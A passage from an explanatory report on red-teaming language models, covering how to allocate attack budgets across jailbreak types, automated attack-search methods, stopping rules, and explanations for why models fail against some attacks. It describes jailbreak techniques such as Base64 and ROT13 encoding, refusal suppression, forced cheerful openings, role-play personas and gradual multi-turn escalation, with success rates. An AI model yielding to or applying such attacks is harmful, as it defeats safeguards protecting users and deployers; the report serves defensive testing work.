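The more serious problem is that successive halving can discard attacks that work rarely but do a lot of damage. Suppose one type of attack makes the assistant refund a £500 order in 2 per cent of attempts, while another obtains a £5 discount in 30 per cent. The refund attack costs the shop £10 per attempt on average, and the discount attack costs £1.50. Successive halving ranks them the other way round because it ranks by success rate. The refund attack has a 67 per cent chance of failing in all of its first 20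 trials, and even one success would probably leave it in the bottom half.

Ranking the types by damage instead of success rate helps only after the refund attack has worked at least once, because a type with no successes scores zero either way. The team would need 149 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success. Under equal allocation, the attack would get 100 trials and have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For goals this serious, it makes sense to set a separate budget and decide the number of trials in advance.

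### Learning from similar attacks

Successive halving treats each arm as unrelated to the others, so it has to try them all. This is impossible when the arms are combinations of many parts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank Capital One, uses about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from a public collection. Pairing each request with one tactic gives 672 million combinations, and using two tactics gives more than 8 trillion.

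An earlier method, WildTeaming, combines these texts at random. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that predicts an arm's reward from its features and can therefore estimate the value of an arm that it has never tried. Each trial works like this:

1. The system draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic.
2. It represents each text as ten numbers, with similar meanings close together.
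3. A very small neural network, with 2,201 adjustable weights, estimates each combination's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. The system draws a random score for each combination from the range that the estimate allows, and selects the highest. Uncertain combinations sometimes get high scores by chance, which provides the exploration. This is called Thompson sampling.
5. An attacker model turns the selected combination into a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply.
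6. The network updates its weights. If the attack succeeded, the system blocks that exact combination from future use, so further successes have to come from other combinations.

A single setting controls how widely the random scores vary, and so how much the system explores. Zymet and colleagues compared a version that favoured exploration with one that favoured exploitation, running each for 10,000 trials against three open-weight models. The table gives success rates per attempt.

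| Target | Random selection | Leaning towards exploration | Leaning towards exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The version of the system that leans towards exploitation succeeded more than twice as often as random selection on all three models. The other version succeeded roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as often. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports the first result as if it applied to both versions.

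As the exploiting version of the selector learned, it concentrated on fewer kinds of request but kept using a wide range of tactics, about 480 different ones in every 500 successes against Mistral-7B. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the target models had protection against particular subjects but not against particular tactics.

Training the selector on one model was partly useful for attacking another. After training on Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version succeeded in 55.5 per cent of attempts on Mistral-7B, almost as many as the version trained on Mistral. After training on Mistral-7B, it succeeded in only 25.4 per cent of attempts on Llama-3-70B, compared with 45.0 per cent for the version trained on Llama. These comparisons favour the transferred selectors, because the figures for training on the same model include early trials, when the network had learned little. Even so, 25.4 per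 cent is nearly three times the rate for random selection on Llama-3-70B, so results from an easy target can be a useful starting point on a harder one.

The study's most striking results, from the HarmBench benchmark, should be read with more caution. The system found a working attack for all 400 harmful behaviours on Mistral-7B and for 93.4 per cent of them on Llama-3-70B, but it had up to 150 attempts per behaviour. With that many attempts, an attack with only a 3 per cent chance of success each time would break 99 per cent of behaviours. The selector had also trained on the same target for 10,000 trials beforehand. The rival methods' results came from an earlier paper and did not include random selection, so the benchmark does not show how much the learned selection contributed.

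All of these results come from three older open-weight models, and a single run of 10,000 trials took between 70 and 120 hours of GPU time. A team with a few dozen attack types and two weeks would get most of the benefit from a much simpler rule.

### When the search exploits the judge

An algorithm that learns from a judge's verdicts will also learn the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts stories too readily, the algorithm writes more of them, and the error grows with each round.

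Horal and colleagues chose their judge to limit false alarms, which would have led their attack planner to pursue weaknesses that did not exist. One candidate caught 98.8 per cent of malicious code, but more than a third of what it flagged was harmless. The judge they used for the competition caught only 75 per cent, but 88 per cent of what it flagged was malicious. The planner may overlook a real weakness if this judge misses it.

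Checking a sample of successes by hand, or with a second judge that the search never used, shows how serious the problem is. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tested cyberattack prompts on four models. Their automated judge classed every stored attack as successful, but a human expert agreed in only 80 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

### Keeping variety on purpose

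The main purpose of Rainbow Teaming was to stop an automated search from settling on one kind of attack. The method keeps an *archive*, a grid in which each cell holds the best attack found so far for one combination of features. In the main experiments, the grid combined ten categories of harm with ten attack styles, so it stored up to 100 attacks.

In each step, the system picks a stored attack at random and chooses a different cell to fill, preferring cells whose current attack is weak. A language model rewrites the attack to suit the new cell. If the new version is too similar to the original, the system discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and the system keeps whichever attack produced the more harmful answer. An attack that works for one subject can therefore become the starting point for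 another, but the judge only compares attacks within the same cell.

The similarity check was essential for keeping the stored attacks varied, which the success rate doesn't measure. Without the check, the share of stored attacks that worked on Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the archive filled up with near-copies. A standard measure of text overlap, where 1 means complete overlap, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

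*MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) starts from a library of 129 attack templates, which a language model sorts into 11 clusters. For each goal, a model selects the three clusters that seem most promising, then picks pairs of styles from them. The selection has two stages because earlier work found that a system performed worse when choosing from too many examples at once. An existing method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) then develops several attacks in parallel and drops the weak ones, and MAD-MAX adds a step that merges promising attacks from different branches. The initial choice depends on the goal, not on the target's past behavior, so the system would begin in much the same way against a model that had resisted those clusters on every previous goal.

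*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that does use past results. It keeps a memory of each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, and of which combinations worked. When it gets a new test case, it looks up similar earlier cases, and a language model uses the record to choose the next attack. A second agent reads recent research papers and adds new attacks to the library, so the library can grow while the memory narrows the choice. But a new attack must first succeed on at least 30 per cent of a small test set, which would keep out the shop's rare and expensive refund attack.

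| Method | What it optimizes | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | The strongest attack in every cell of a grid | About 92% of stored attacks worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B |
| MAD-MAX | One success per goal, with few queries | Broke 97% of 50 goals across two models with 10.9 queries on average; TAP broke 66% with 23.3 |
| AutoRedTeamer | Success rate over a set of test cases, then coverage and cost | 82% on Llama-3.1-70B, 69% on GPT-4o, 96% on Mixtral-8x7B and 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

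These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because Rainbow Teaming's is a share of attacks already selected for its archive, while the other two are shares of goals or test cases. Schoepf and colleagues changed several parts of TAP at once, so their comparison does not show whether the clusters, the merging or a filter for near-duplicates caused the difference. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better than AutoRedTeamer, reaching 76 per cent. AutoRedTeamer's clearest advantage was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the best of the other methods, a fixed prompt written by an expert, succeeded in 14 per cent of cases. All of the target models are now old.

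The archive is the easiest of these ideas for a red team to use by hand. The team can keep a spreadsheet with goals as rows and attack types as columns, and record the best attempt in each cell, which makes neglected areas obvious.

### Many versions of one flaw

Narrowing can produce a large number of successes that all come from the same weakness. When Zymet and colleagues attacked Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version of their system succeeded 4,500 times across 1,052 different requests, while random selection succeeded 876 times across 864. The exploiting version had five times as many successes but covered only about 22 per cent more requests. The exploring version succeeded only 1,552 times but covered 1,321 requests.

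People also narrow the set of attacks. Purpura and colleagues note that crowdworkers can turn a successful prompt into a template, changing a word or two each time and adding little coverage. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may find narrow exploits that work on only one model, which could create a false sense of security.

The simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget for attack types the team has dropped. In the successive-halving example, another 640 trials would allow 40 more for each of the 16 types eliminated in the first round. The chance of the refund attack succeeding at least once would rise from 33 to 70 per cent. Some of the reserve should also go to open-ended testing.

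Diversity scores can also help prevent this narrowing, but they mostly measure differences between texts. Two attacks can share hardly any words and still exploit the same weakness in a filter, so a search that maximizes such a score may produce varied prompts that all stop working after one fix. The scores are more useful for detecting a lack of diversity, since prompts with nearly identical text are certainly not diverse.

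A better approach is to count flaws instead of successes. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) studies how to divide requests among several sources to find as many new items as possible. For each source, its method estimates the chance that the next request will reveal something new by dividing the number of items that have appeared exactly once by the number of requests. If many items have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. This estimate comes from work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing on German wartime ciphers.

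Applied to attack types, this can reverse the team's priorities, as in this invented example:

| Attack type | Attempts | Successes | Different flaws | Flaws seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 200 | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Encodings | 200 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Persuasion | 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4% |

Role-play has by far the highest success rate, but after sixty successes the team has seen both of the flaws it exposes many times and is unlikely to learn much from another. Persuasion rarely works, but each success so far has revealed something different.

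The team has to decide when two successful attacks count as the same flaw. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) counts a failure as new if the repairs already in place for earlier failures would not prevent it, so two attacks that a single change would stop count as one flaw. For example, decoding Morse before the output filter reads it would not stop the assistant from spelling the code backwards, so those are two flaws.

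Repairing a model changes which attacks work on it, so the old susceptibility profile no longer applies, and only a new survey after each repair can show where the weaknesses are now. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,500 attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B with their method, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them, and tested it on the other 300. The success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. They then ran the whole search again on the repaired model, and 39 per cent of the attacks in the new archive worked. The training had made the model much safer, but the test on the 300 held-out attacks greatly exaggerated the improvement because those attacks came from a search against the old model.

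### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The same thing happens when a developer tests a new safeguard with a fixed set of published attacks. This tests whether the safeguard stops attacks devised for other systems, often before the safeguard existed. An adaptive attacker targets the safeguard itself and uses each reply to decide what to try next. If a filter blocks a request, she changes one word to learn whether that word mattered. A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of all variations may look nearly perfect on a fixed set, but the attacker needs only one variation that it misses, and the replies help her find it.

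In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. A safeguard that turns a two-minute attack into a two-day one may still be worth having for a shop protecting a £5 discount code. But the shop's owner can learn how much longer an attack takes only from an adaptive test that records the attacker's effort.

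### When to stop

Most red-teaming exercises end when the money or time runs out. Reaching that limit gives no information about the target, so a team also needs a rule for when to abandon a single attack type and another for when to end the search.

A red team can abandon an attack type once its highest plausible success rate is below the lowest rate the model's owner cares about. After 300 attempts with no successes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the success rate. The team can also stop pursuing a type that works once it can reproduce the model's failure and explain it well enough for someone to fix it. Further successes are useful only if the owner wants training data.

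For the search as a whole, the Good-Turing estimate suggests when new attempts have become unproductive. Software testers already use it this way in fuzzing, where one program feeds another millions of generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) describes a fuzzing run in which, after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 of the paths through the program had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was below 1 in a million.

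Red teams have far fewer attempts, and a small sample makes the estimate unreliable. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the idea to a method for sorting data into groups, warns that a stopping rule based on this estimate alone can halt too early for that reason. Role-play may still reveal more flaws, even though its estimate in the table above is 0 per cent.

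A 95 per cent limit is reliable when the number of attempts is fixed in advance. If the team instead recalculates the limit after every attempt and stops as soon as the result looks good, it has many chances to stop when the limit happens to be too low.

Li and colleagues developed a limit that remains valid however often the team checks the results. Their method resembles a series of bets against a claim, such as "the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is at least 1 per cent". In a simplified version, a gambler starts with £1. Each test with no new failure multiplies her money by 1.01, and a new failure wipes out nearly all of it. If the claim is true, she has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. The team can therefore reject the claim and stop testing as soon as she reaches £20, which would take about 300 tests if none revealed a new failure. The full method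 averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so an early new failure does not ruin the rest of the test.

The basic method assumes that each test is an independent sample of how people will use the system, but an attacker doesn't sample from ordinary use. If one customer request in 10,000 would make the assistant reveal the code, a developer could correctly conclude that new failures are rare, but an attacker who discovered that request could send it every time. Extensions of the method allow for an imperfect judge and for tests drawn from a different but known distribution. They still measure the risk from a specified distribution of inputs, and nobody knows the distribution of attacks people haven't invented yet.

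A red team can still apply the limit to its own procedure. If it draws attacks at random from a fixed library, a low limit means that more draws from it are unlikely to reveal anything new. The sensible response is to change the library, the attack method or the tester before ending the search. If two or three quite different approaches have each stopped producing new flaws, the team has a reasonable case for stopping until the owner changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool or hears of an attack outside the library.

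## Why a system resists one attack type and fails against another

Suppose the shop's assistant resists persuasion but reveals the discount code to anyone who asks in Morse. The right repair depends on the cause. If the model never learned to refuse requests in Morse, its developer could train it on examples. If the output filter can't decode Morse, putting a decoder in front of the filter would take less work. The cause also affects what the red team should try next and whether it should expect the same weakness in another model. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same system.

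### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One, called *competing objectives*, is that the goals a model is trained on can conflict. A model first learns to continue text (*pretraining*), and later training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or by producing text that would be very unusual in its pretraining data.

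An attack might tell the model to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing. Developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary writing, so the model then tends to go on to answer. A related attack bans the phrases that refusals usually contain.

If the explanation is right, these attacks should stop working when the conflict disappears. Wei and colleagues tried them on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. When they replaced the cheerful opening with a plain greeting, the number of requests that GPT-4 answered fell from seven to two. When they reversed the rules about refusal phrases, it fell from eight to none. In a sample this small, the first drop could be chance, but the second is unlikely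 to be.

The explanation also implies that larger models will have the same problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train them to do. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may have to start in pretraining.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues call their other explanation *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining text includes many languages, ciphers and file formats, while safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of requests. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions in Base64 without learning to refuse harmful ones. If this explanation is right, attacks should work in any form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover.

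GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38 per cent. When only the request was in Base64, the figures were 9 per cent and zero, so the request's unfamiliar form does not fully explain the attack's success. The researchers infer that what a model has already written also influences whether it refuses, and that encoding the answer weakens this influence.

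Their strongest attack combined both ideas and worked on 94 per cent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on both models. These models are long out of date. Their developers had not published the details of their safety training, so the researchers could check the explanations only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the explanations as a hypothesis.

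In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested mismatched generalization on gpt-oss-20b, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI. They reasoned that a model might learn to resist individual techniques but not combinations, because there are too many combinations to train on. Asking for a table that contrasts good and bad answers succeeded in one of seven categories of harm. When they also asked the model to rate its own answer, the attack succeeded in five. Adding an expert persona made no further difference.

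Shida and colleagues report this as a rise from 14.3 to 71.4 per cent, but there were only seven categories, so the rise is from one to five. They give no results for the self-rating alone, which may account for most of the increase. They also suggest a different explanation, that doing several tasks at once leaves the model with less capacity for judging safety. If so, adding unrelated arithmetic to a harmful request should work about as well, but they did not test this.

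Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to give them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found some support for this when they sent harmful requests unchanged and collected 100 replies to each. By the stricter of two judges, half of the requests succeeded at least once. However, a judge that wrongly accepted just 0.7 per cent of refusals, independently each time, would produce the same result. If the figure is right, an attack only has to make harmful answers that the model already sometimes gives more likely.

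### Uneven training and patched attacks

Developers train against the attacks they know about, so a model may have been trained far more on some types than on others. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes building such training data by disguising harmful requests in several ways, such as wrapping them in role-play or hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. The researchers kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. A model may learn a general lesson from such examples, but that lesson isn't guaranteed to extend to disguises outside the set.

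This explanation predicts that a system will strongly resist well-known attacks but be weak against others that are no more sophisticated. Claude v1.3 fit this pattern. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, and the most effective one worked on 75 per cent of requests with GPT-4. On Claude, three of the four never worked and the other worked on 9 per cent of requests, according to the paper's table (its text gives zero for all four). Claude even refused a harmless request in the same role-play, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format. But it answered more than a third of the harmful requests when they were encoded in Base64.

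A patch can be even narrower, stopping particular prompts but not the attack type. *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared automated attack programs on the same 50 goals, with up to 40 queries per goal. The table gives the share of goals on which each program succeeded.

| Attack program | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, which rewrites jailbreak templates written by people | 98% | 12% | 0% |
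| PAP, which uses techniques of persuasion | 96% | 92% | 16% |
| RedAgent, which chooses among many strategies and remembers what worked | 100% | 100% | 74% |

GPTFuzzer and PAP did about equally well against Gemini Pro but very differently against GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPTFuzzer does well where developers have not yet defended against popular templates. The results fit this explanation, although nobody outside the companies knows which templates they have defended against.

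Timm and colleagues rewrote published prompts for their survey because of the risk of such narrow patches. A red team that tries only the famous version of an attack may conclude that a model resists the whole attack type when it resists only that text. Trying a few newly written techniques of the same type would show whether the resistance is broader.

### Whether the model understands the attack

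A model that can't read Morse code can't follow an instruction written in it, however poor its safety training. We should therefore expect some weaknesses to appear only as models become more capable.

Wei and colleagues saw this when they compared GPT-4 with the older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 answered 3 per cent of the harmful requests in Base64, and another 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, usually because it had not understood. GPT-3.5 also failed on a harmless request in Base64. GPT-4 understood and answered about a third of the harmful ones. The best role-play prompt worked on 97 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75 per cent with GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore easier to attack with encodings and harder to attack with role-play, and a single overall score would have hidden both differences.

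The researchers also tried ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 answered 16 per cent of the ROT13 requests and gave unclear replies to 62 per cent. The researchers expected a later model to read ROT13 reliably, which would make the attack more dangerous unless safety training caught up.

A model's understanding of a prompt also limits the quality of its answer. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks which got past refusal more often usually produced more useful answers too, but many attacks that used ciphers or rare languages produced much poorer answers than their low refusal rates suggested. The researchers think these attacks probably damage the model's answers and may become a greater threat as models get better at such languages and ciphers.

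In an extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in rare languages succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time across three open-weight models when scored by keyword matching, but only 2.7 per cent when scored by a model that also assessed the content. A keyword list probably misses refusals in an unfamiliar language and counts nonsense as success. A red team using such a list would put rare languages at the top of the susceptibility profile, even though the models hardly ever gave a useful answer.

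### Safeguards that see part of an attack

A filter can block only what it recognises in the text it receives. Suppose the shop's filter reads one message at a time, and a customer asks whether the code starts with a letter, then whether that letter comes before M, and so on. Each question and answer looks harmless on its own, and the filter never receives them together. Shida and colleagues note that gradual escalation is hard to detect for this reason.

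A filter can also be less capable than the model it protects. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request or answer written in it. They argue that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model, or attackers will exploit the model's abilities that the safeguards lack.

If this explanation is right, spreading a request over several messages should work where putting it all in one message fails, and the difference should shrink once the filter reads the whole conversation.

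Scale AI, which supplies training data and model evaluations, produced early evidence that conversations can defeat defences designed for single prompts. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared expert human red teamers, who attacked four defences through a chat interface, with six automated attacks. The human conversations succeeded markedly more often. The researchers published the 537 successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each.

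The comparison changed both the attacker, from programs to people, and the format, from mostly single prompts to long conversations, at the same time. It also does not show that narrow filters were the cause. The red teamers recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model after *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove such knowledge. Unlearning changes the model itself, so a filter that reads one message at a time cannot explain that result. The model may have had little safety training on long conversations, which would be another case of mismatched generalization.

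### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could react to the model's replies.

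| Model | Single-turn success rate, per prompt | Multi-turn success rate, per attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No more than 3.64% | 16.20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Most of the models resisted multi-turn attacks less well than single-turn attacks, but Amazon's three Nova models resisted them much better. This reversal strongly supports Conley and Chang's conclusion that single-turn results don't reliably predict multi-turn resistance. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because Nova Micro's single-turn and multi-turn rates are 34 points apart. The margin of error on its multi-turn rate would be about 9 points even if each of its roughly 97 conversations counted as only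 one observation.

The size of each gap is harder to interpret because the columns measure different things. Conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the multi-turn figures do not give the share of conversations in which an attacker eventually succeeded. That share could be higher. The two tests also seem to have used different attack goals. Hate speech, profanity and specialized advice had the highest success rates in the single-turn test, while the multi-turn categories included murder and getting the model to reveal its prompt.

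Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families:

- role-play and adopting a persona
- ambiguous or misleading context
- reframing a request after a refusal
- splitting a request into pieces and reassembling the answers
- gradual escalation, often called Crescendo

Across all the models, success rates ranged from 20 per cent for gradual escalation to 30 per cent for role-play. Within each attack family, the most and least vulnerable models were between 80 and 89 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang take this as a reason to publish results by family. But the models' overall rates already differed by 80 points, so gaps of roughly that size would appear in every family even if each model were equally vulnerable to all five. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, for example, had high rates in all five. The gaps mainly show that some models are much more vulnerable in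 conversation generally. Conley and Chang also observe that models with low overall rates, such as Claude Opus 4.5, still varied between families, which is more relevant to susceptibility profiles.

The researchers tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so the results do not describe a complete system such as a shop's assistant. Narrow filters are therefore unlikely to explain most of the multi-turn failures, although a model's provider may run filters that outside testers can't see. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that extra safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it, and that the model sets a floor for any product built on it. Her claim about the floor is true of harmful advice, which comes from the model itself, but not of a secret that the owner keeps out of the system prompt.

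Cisco has a commercial interest in these conclusions. In its blog post about the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense. Cisco also says that models with wide gaps tended to come from companies that publicly emphasize capability, and those with narrower gaps from companies that emphasize safety. A company's emphasis can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.4 had twice the multi-turn rate of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano from the same company (24.68 per cent against 12.18 and 12.61).

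### Configuration

The comparison between the two Grok results is the closest of Cisco's comparisons to a controlled experiment, because both results come from the same model with one setting changed. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded half as often when reasoning was on, meaning the model worked through a problem before replying.

The result does not show why the reasoning setting mattered. xAI's model may use the extra text to work out where a conversation is heading, or xAI may have done more safety training with reasoning on. Shida and colleagues expect reasoning to be less helpful against attacks that give the model many tasks at once. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.8, described earlier, turning on extended thinking made no clear difference. A red team therefore needs to test the settings the owner will use.

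An attack's success can depend as much on where its text enters the system as on its content. Wei and colleagues found that the same role-play text succeeded on none of the 32 requests when GPT-4 received it as a user's message, but on 53 per cent when it was the system prompt. Most attackers can't edit a system prompt, but a developer who writes a colourful persona into one may accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

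A system prompt can also create a weakness specific to one product. Xu and colleagues attacked a custom version of ChatGPT for mathematics. It refused a harmful request in a general jailbreak but complied when they presented the same request as part of a mathematical task. They then found working attacks on 60 popular custom versions, using fewer than two queries each on average, and concluded that external data and tools make models more vulnerable. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they also tailored the attack goals to each product. A fair test would use the same goals with and without the external data and tools.

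### Evidence from inside models

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, successful ones should leave similar traces inside the model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such a trace in five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which gave 10,800 attempts, apparently including the unmodified requests. They recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each prompt, then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from those activations whether the attack would succeed.

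The probes were right at least 70 per cent of the time on attack methods seen in training, and over 80 per cent on three of the models. Kirch and colleagues then left one method out of the training data and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy on four of the models fell to between 41 and 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that different attack methods succeed through different internal features.

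A probe could get these results by learning to identify each attack method and how often it worked, which would not help with a method it had never seen. To check that the probes had found something that affects behaviour, the researchers used them to alter the activations while the models were answering plain harmful requests. Shifting the activations in the direction that the best type of probe associated with successful attacks raised the average compliance rate from 21 to 41 per cent, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to about 5 per cent. The probes had therefore found features that influence refusal, although this does not prove that each attack method uses different features.

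Kirch and colleagues say that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not detect. Ministral 8B, the exception among the five models, had no explicit safety training, and probes trained on it kept an average accuracy of 74 to 79 per cent on unseen methods. Perhaps safety training creates some of the differences between attack types by blocking some routes and leaving others open, but one model is too little evidence to say.

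### Chance differences between training runs

The explanations so far all trace a weakness to something a developer did or left out, but some differences between models may come from randomness in training, such as the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this randomness matters.

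The researchers started with small models of 1 billion parameters pretrained on 25 collections of data, with three models per collection that differed only in their random seed. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how closely the models agreed on which prompts worked.

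| What differed between the two models | Correlation between their results |
|---|---|
| Only the order of examples in later training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run | 0.811 |
| The pretraining run and its data | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining with a new seed changed which attack types a model was weak against far more than reordering the later training did, and almost as much as changing both the seed and the data. Repeating a run with the original seed on different hardware gave a model only slightly more like the original than a model trained with a new seed. But the data accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed overall.

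This makes it risky to explain every difference between two models by their developers' choices. A model might resist Morse and fail against Pig Latin because of the random start of its training, which the company's records wouldn't reveal. But all 150 models had the same safety data, so the experiment doesn't rule out uneven safety training as a cause. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the judge checked only for refusal, so a useless answer in a garbled language would have counted as a successful attack.

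### Testing the explanations against each other

The Nova models are a good test because most of the explanations predict the opposite of what happened. If competing objectives were the main cause, a long and friendly conversation would make a model more willing to help. If safety training consisted mostly of single prompts, conversations would be the weak point. Amazon may have trained the Nova models mainly on conversations, but Conley and Chang's study contains no evidence of this.

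Limited capability could explain the reversal if the models lose track of attacks that depend on earlier messages. The lower multi-turn rates of GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano fit this explanation. But Nova 2 Lite, which is presumably more capable than the older Nova Lite, had a much lower multi-turn rate (7.89 per cent against 28.87). If the newer model is better at following a conversation, its rate should have been higher under this explanation.

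The simplest explanation may be that the tests use different goals. If the Nova models are unusually willing to produce profanity or specialized advice, and the single-turn test contains many such requests, they will do badly on it and better on a multi-turn test with other goals. A tester could check this by giving a Nova model the same goals as single prompts and in multi-turn conversations, along with harmless goals of similar length. If the reversal disappears with matched goals, the choice of goals caused it. If it remains and the model also fails to complete the harmless conversations, the model probably can't follow multi-turn conversations well. If it completes the harmless conversations but refuses the harmful ones, its training has probably made it more careful in conversation.

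Uneven training and a blind spot in a filter are harder to tell apart because both can produce the same profile. Timm and colleagues give both as reasons why an encoding might help an attack. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses plain requests for the code but answers requests in Morse. The model may have learned to refuse only plain-text requests, or it may never refuse, and a filter that can't decode Morse may be blocking the plain ones. The red team can find out by running the same requests with the filter on and off.

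| Test | If the model refuses only in plain text | If only the filter protects the code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, filter on | Fails | Fails |
| Morse request, filter on | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Plain request, filter off | Fails | Succeeds |
| Morse request, filter off | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The two cases give different results only when the plain request is sent with the filter off, so a team that tests only the finished product could try every encoding it knows and never find the cause. Adding a Morse decoder to the filter would not reveal the cause either, because it would stop the attack in both cases.

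A team that can't switch off the filter has to rely on clues to tell whether the filter or the model blocked a request. An instant error message suggests the filter, while a refusal that refers to the details of the request probably comes from the model. Neither clue is conclusive, since a developer can train a model to give a standard refusal or use another model to write the filter's messages.

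### Carrying a profile to another model

Different models often have different weak points even when testers use the same attacks. In Kirch and colleagues' study, a request for an encyclopedia-style article worked best on Gemma 7B (35 per cent success), a pretend developer mode worked best on Llama 3.1 8B (40 per cent), and a planted opening worked best on Qwen 2.5 7B (over 60 per cent). A role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023 still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on Ministral 8B.

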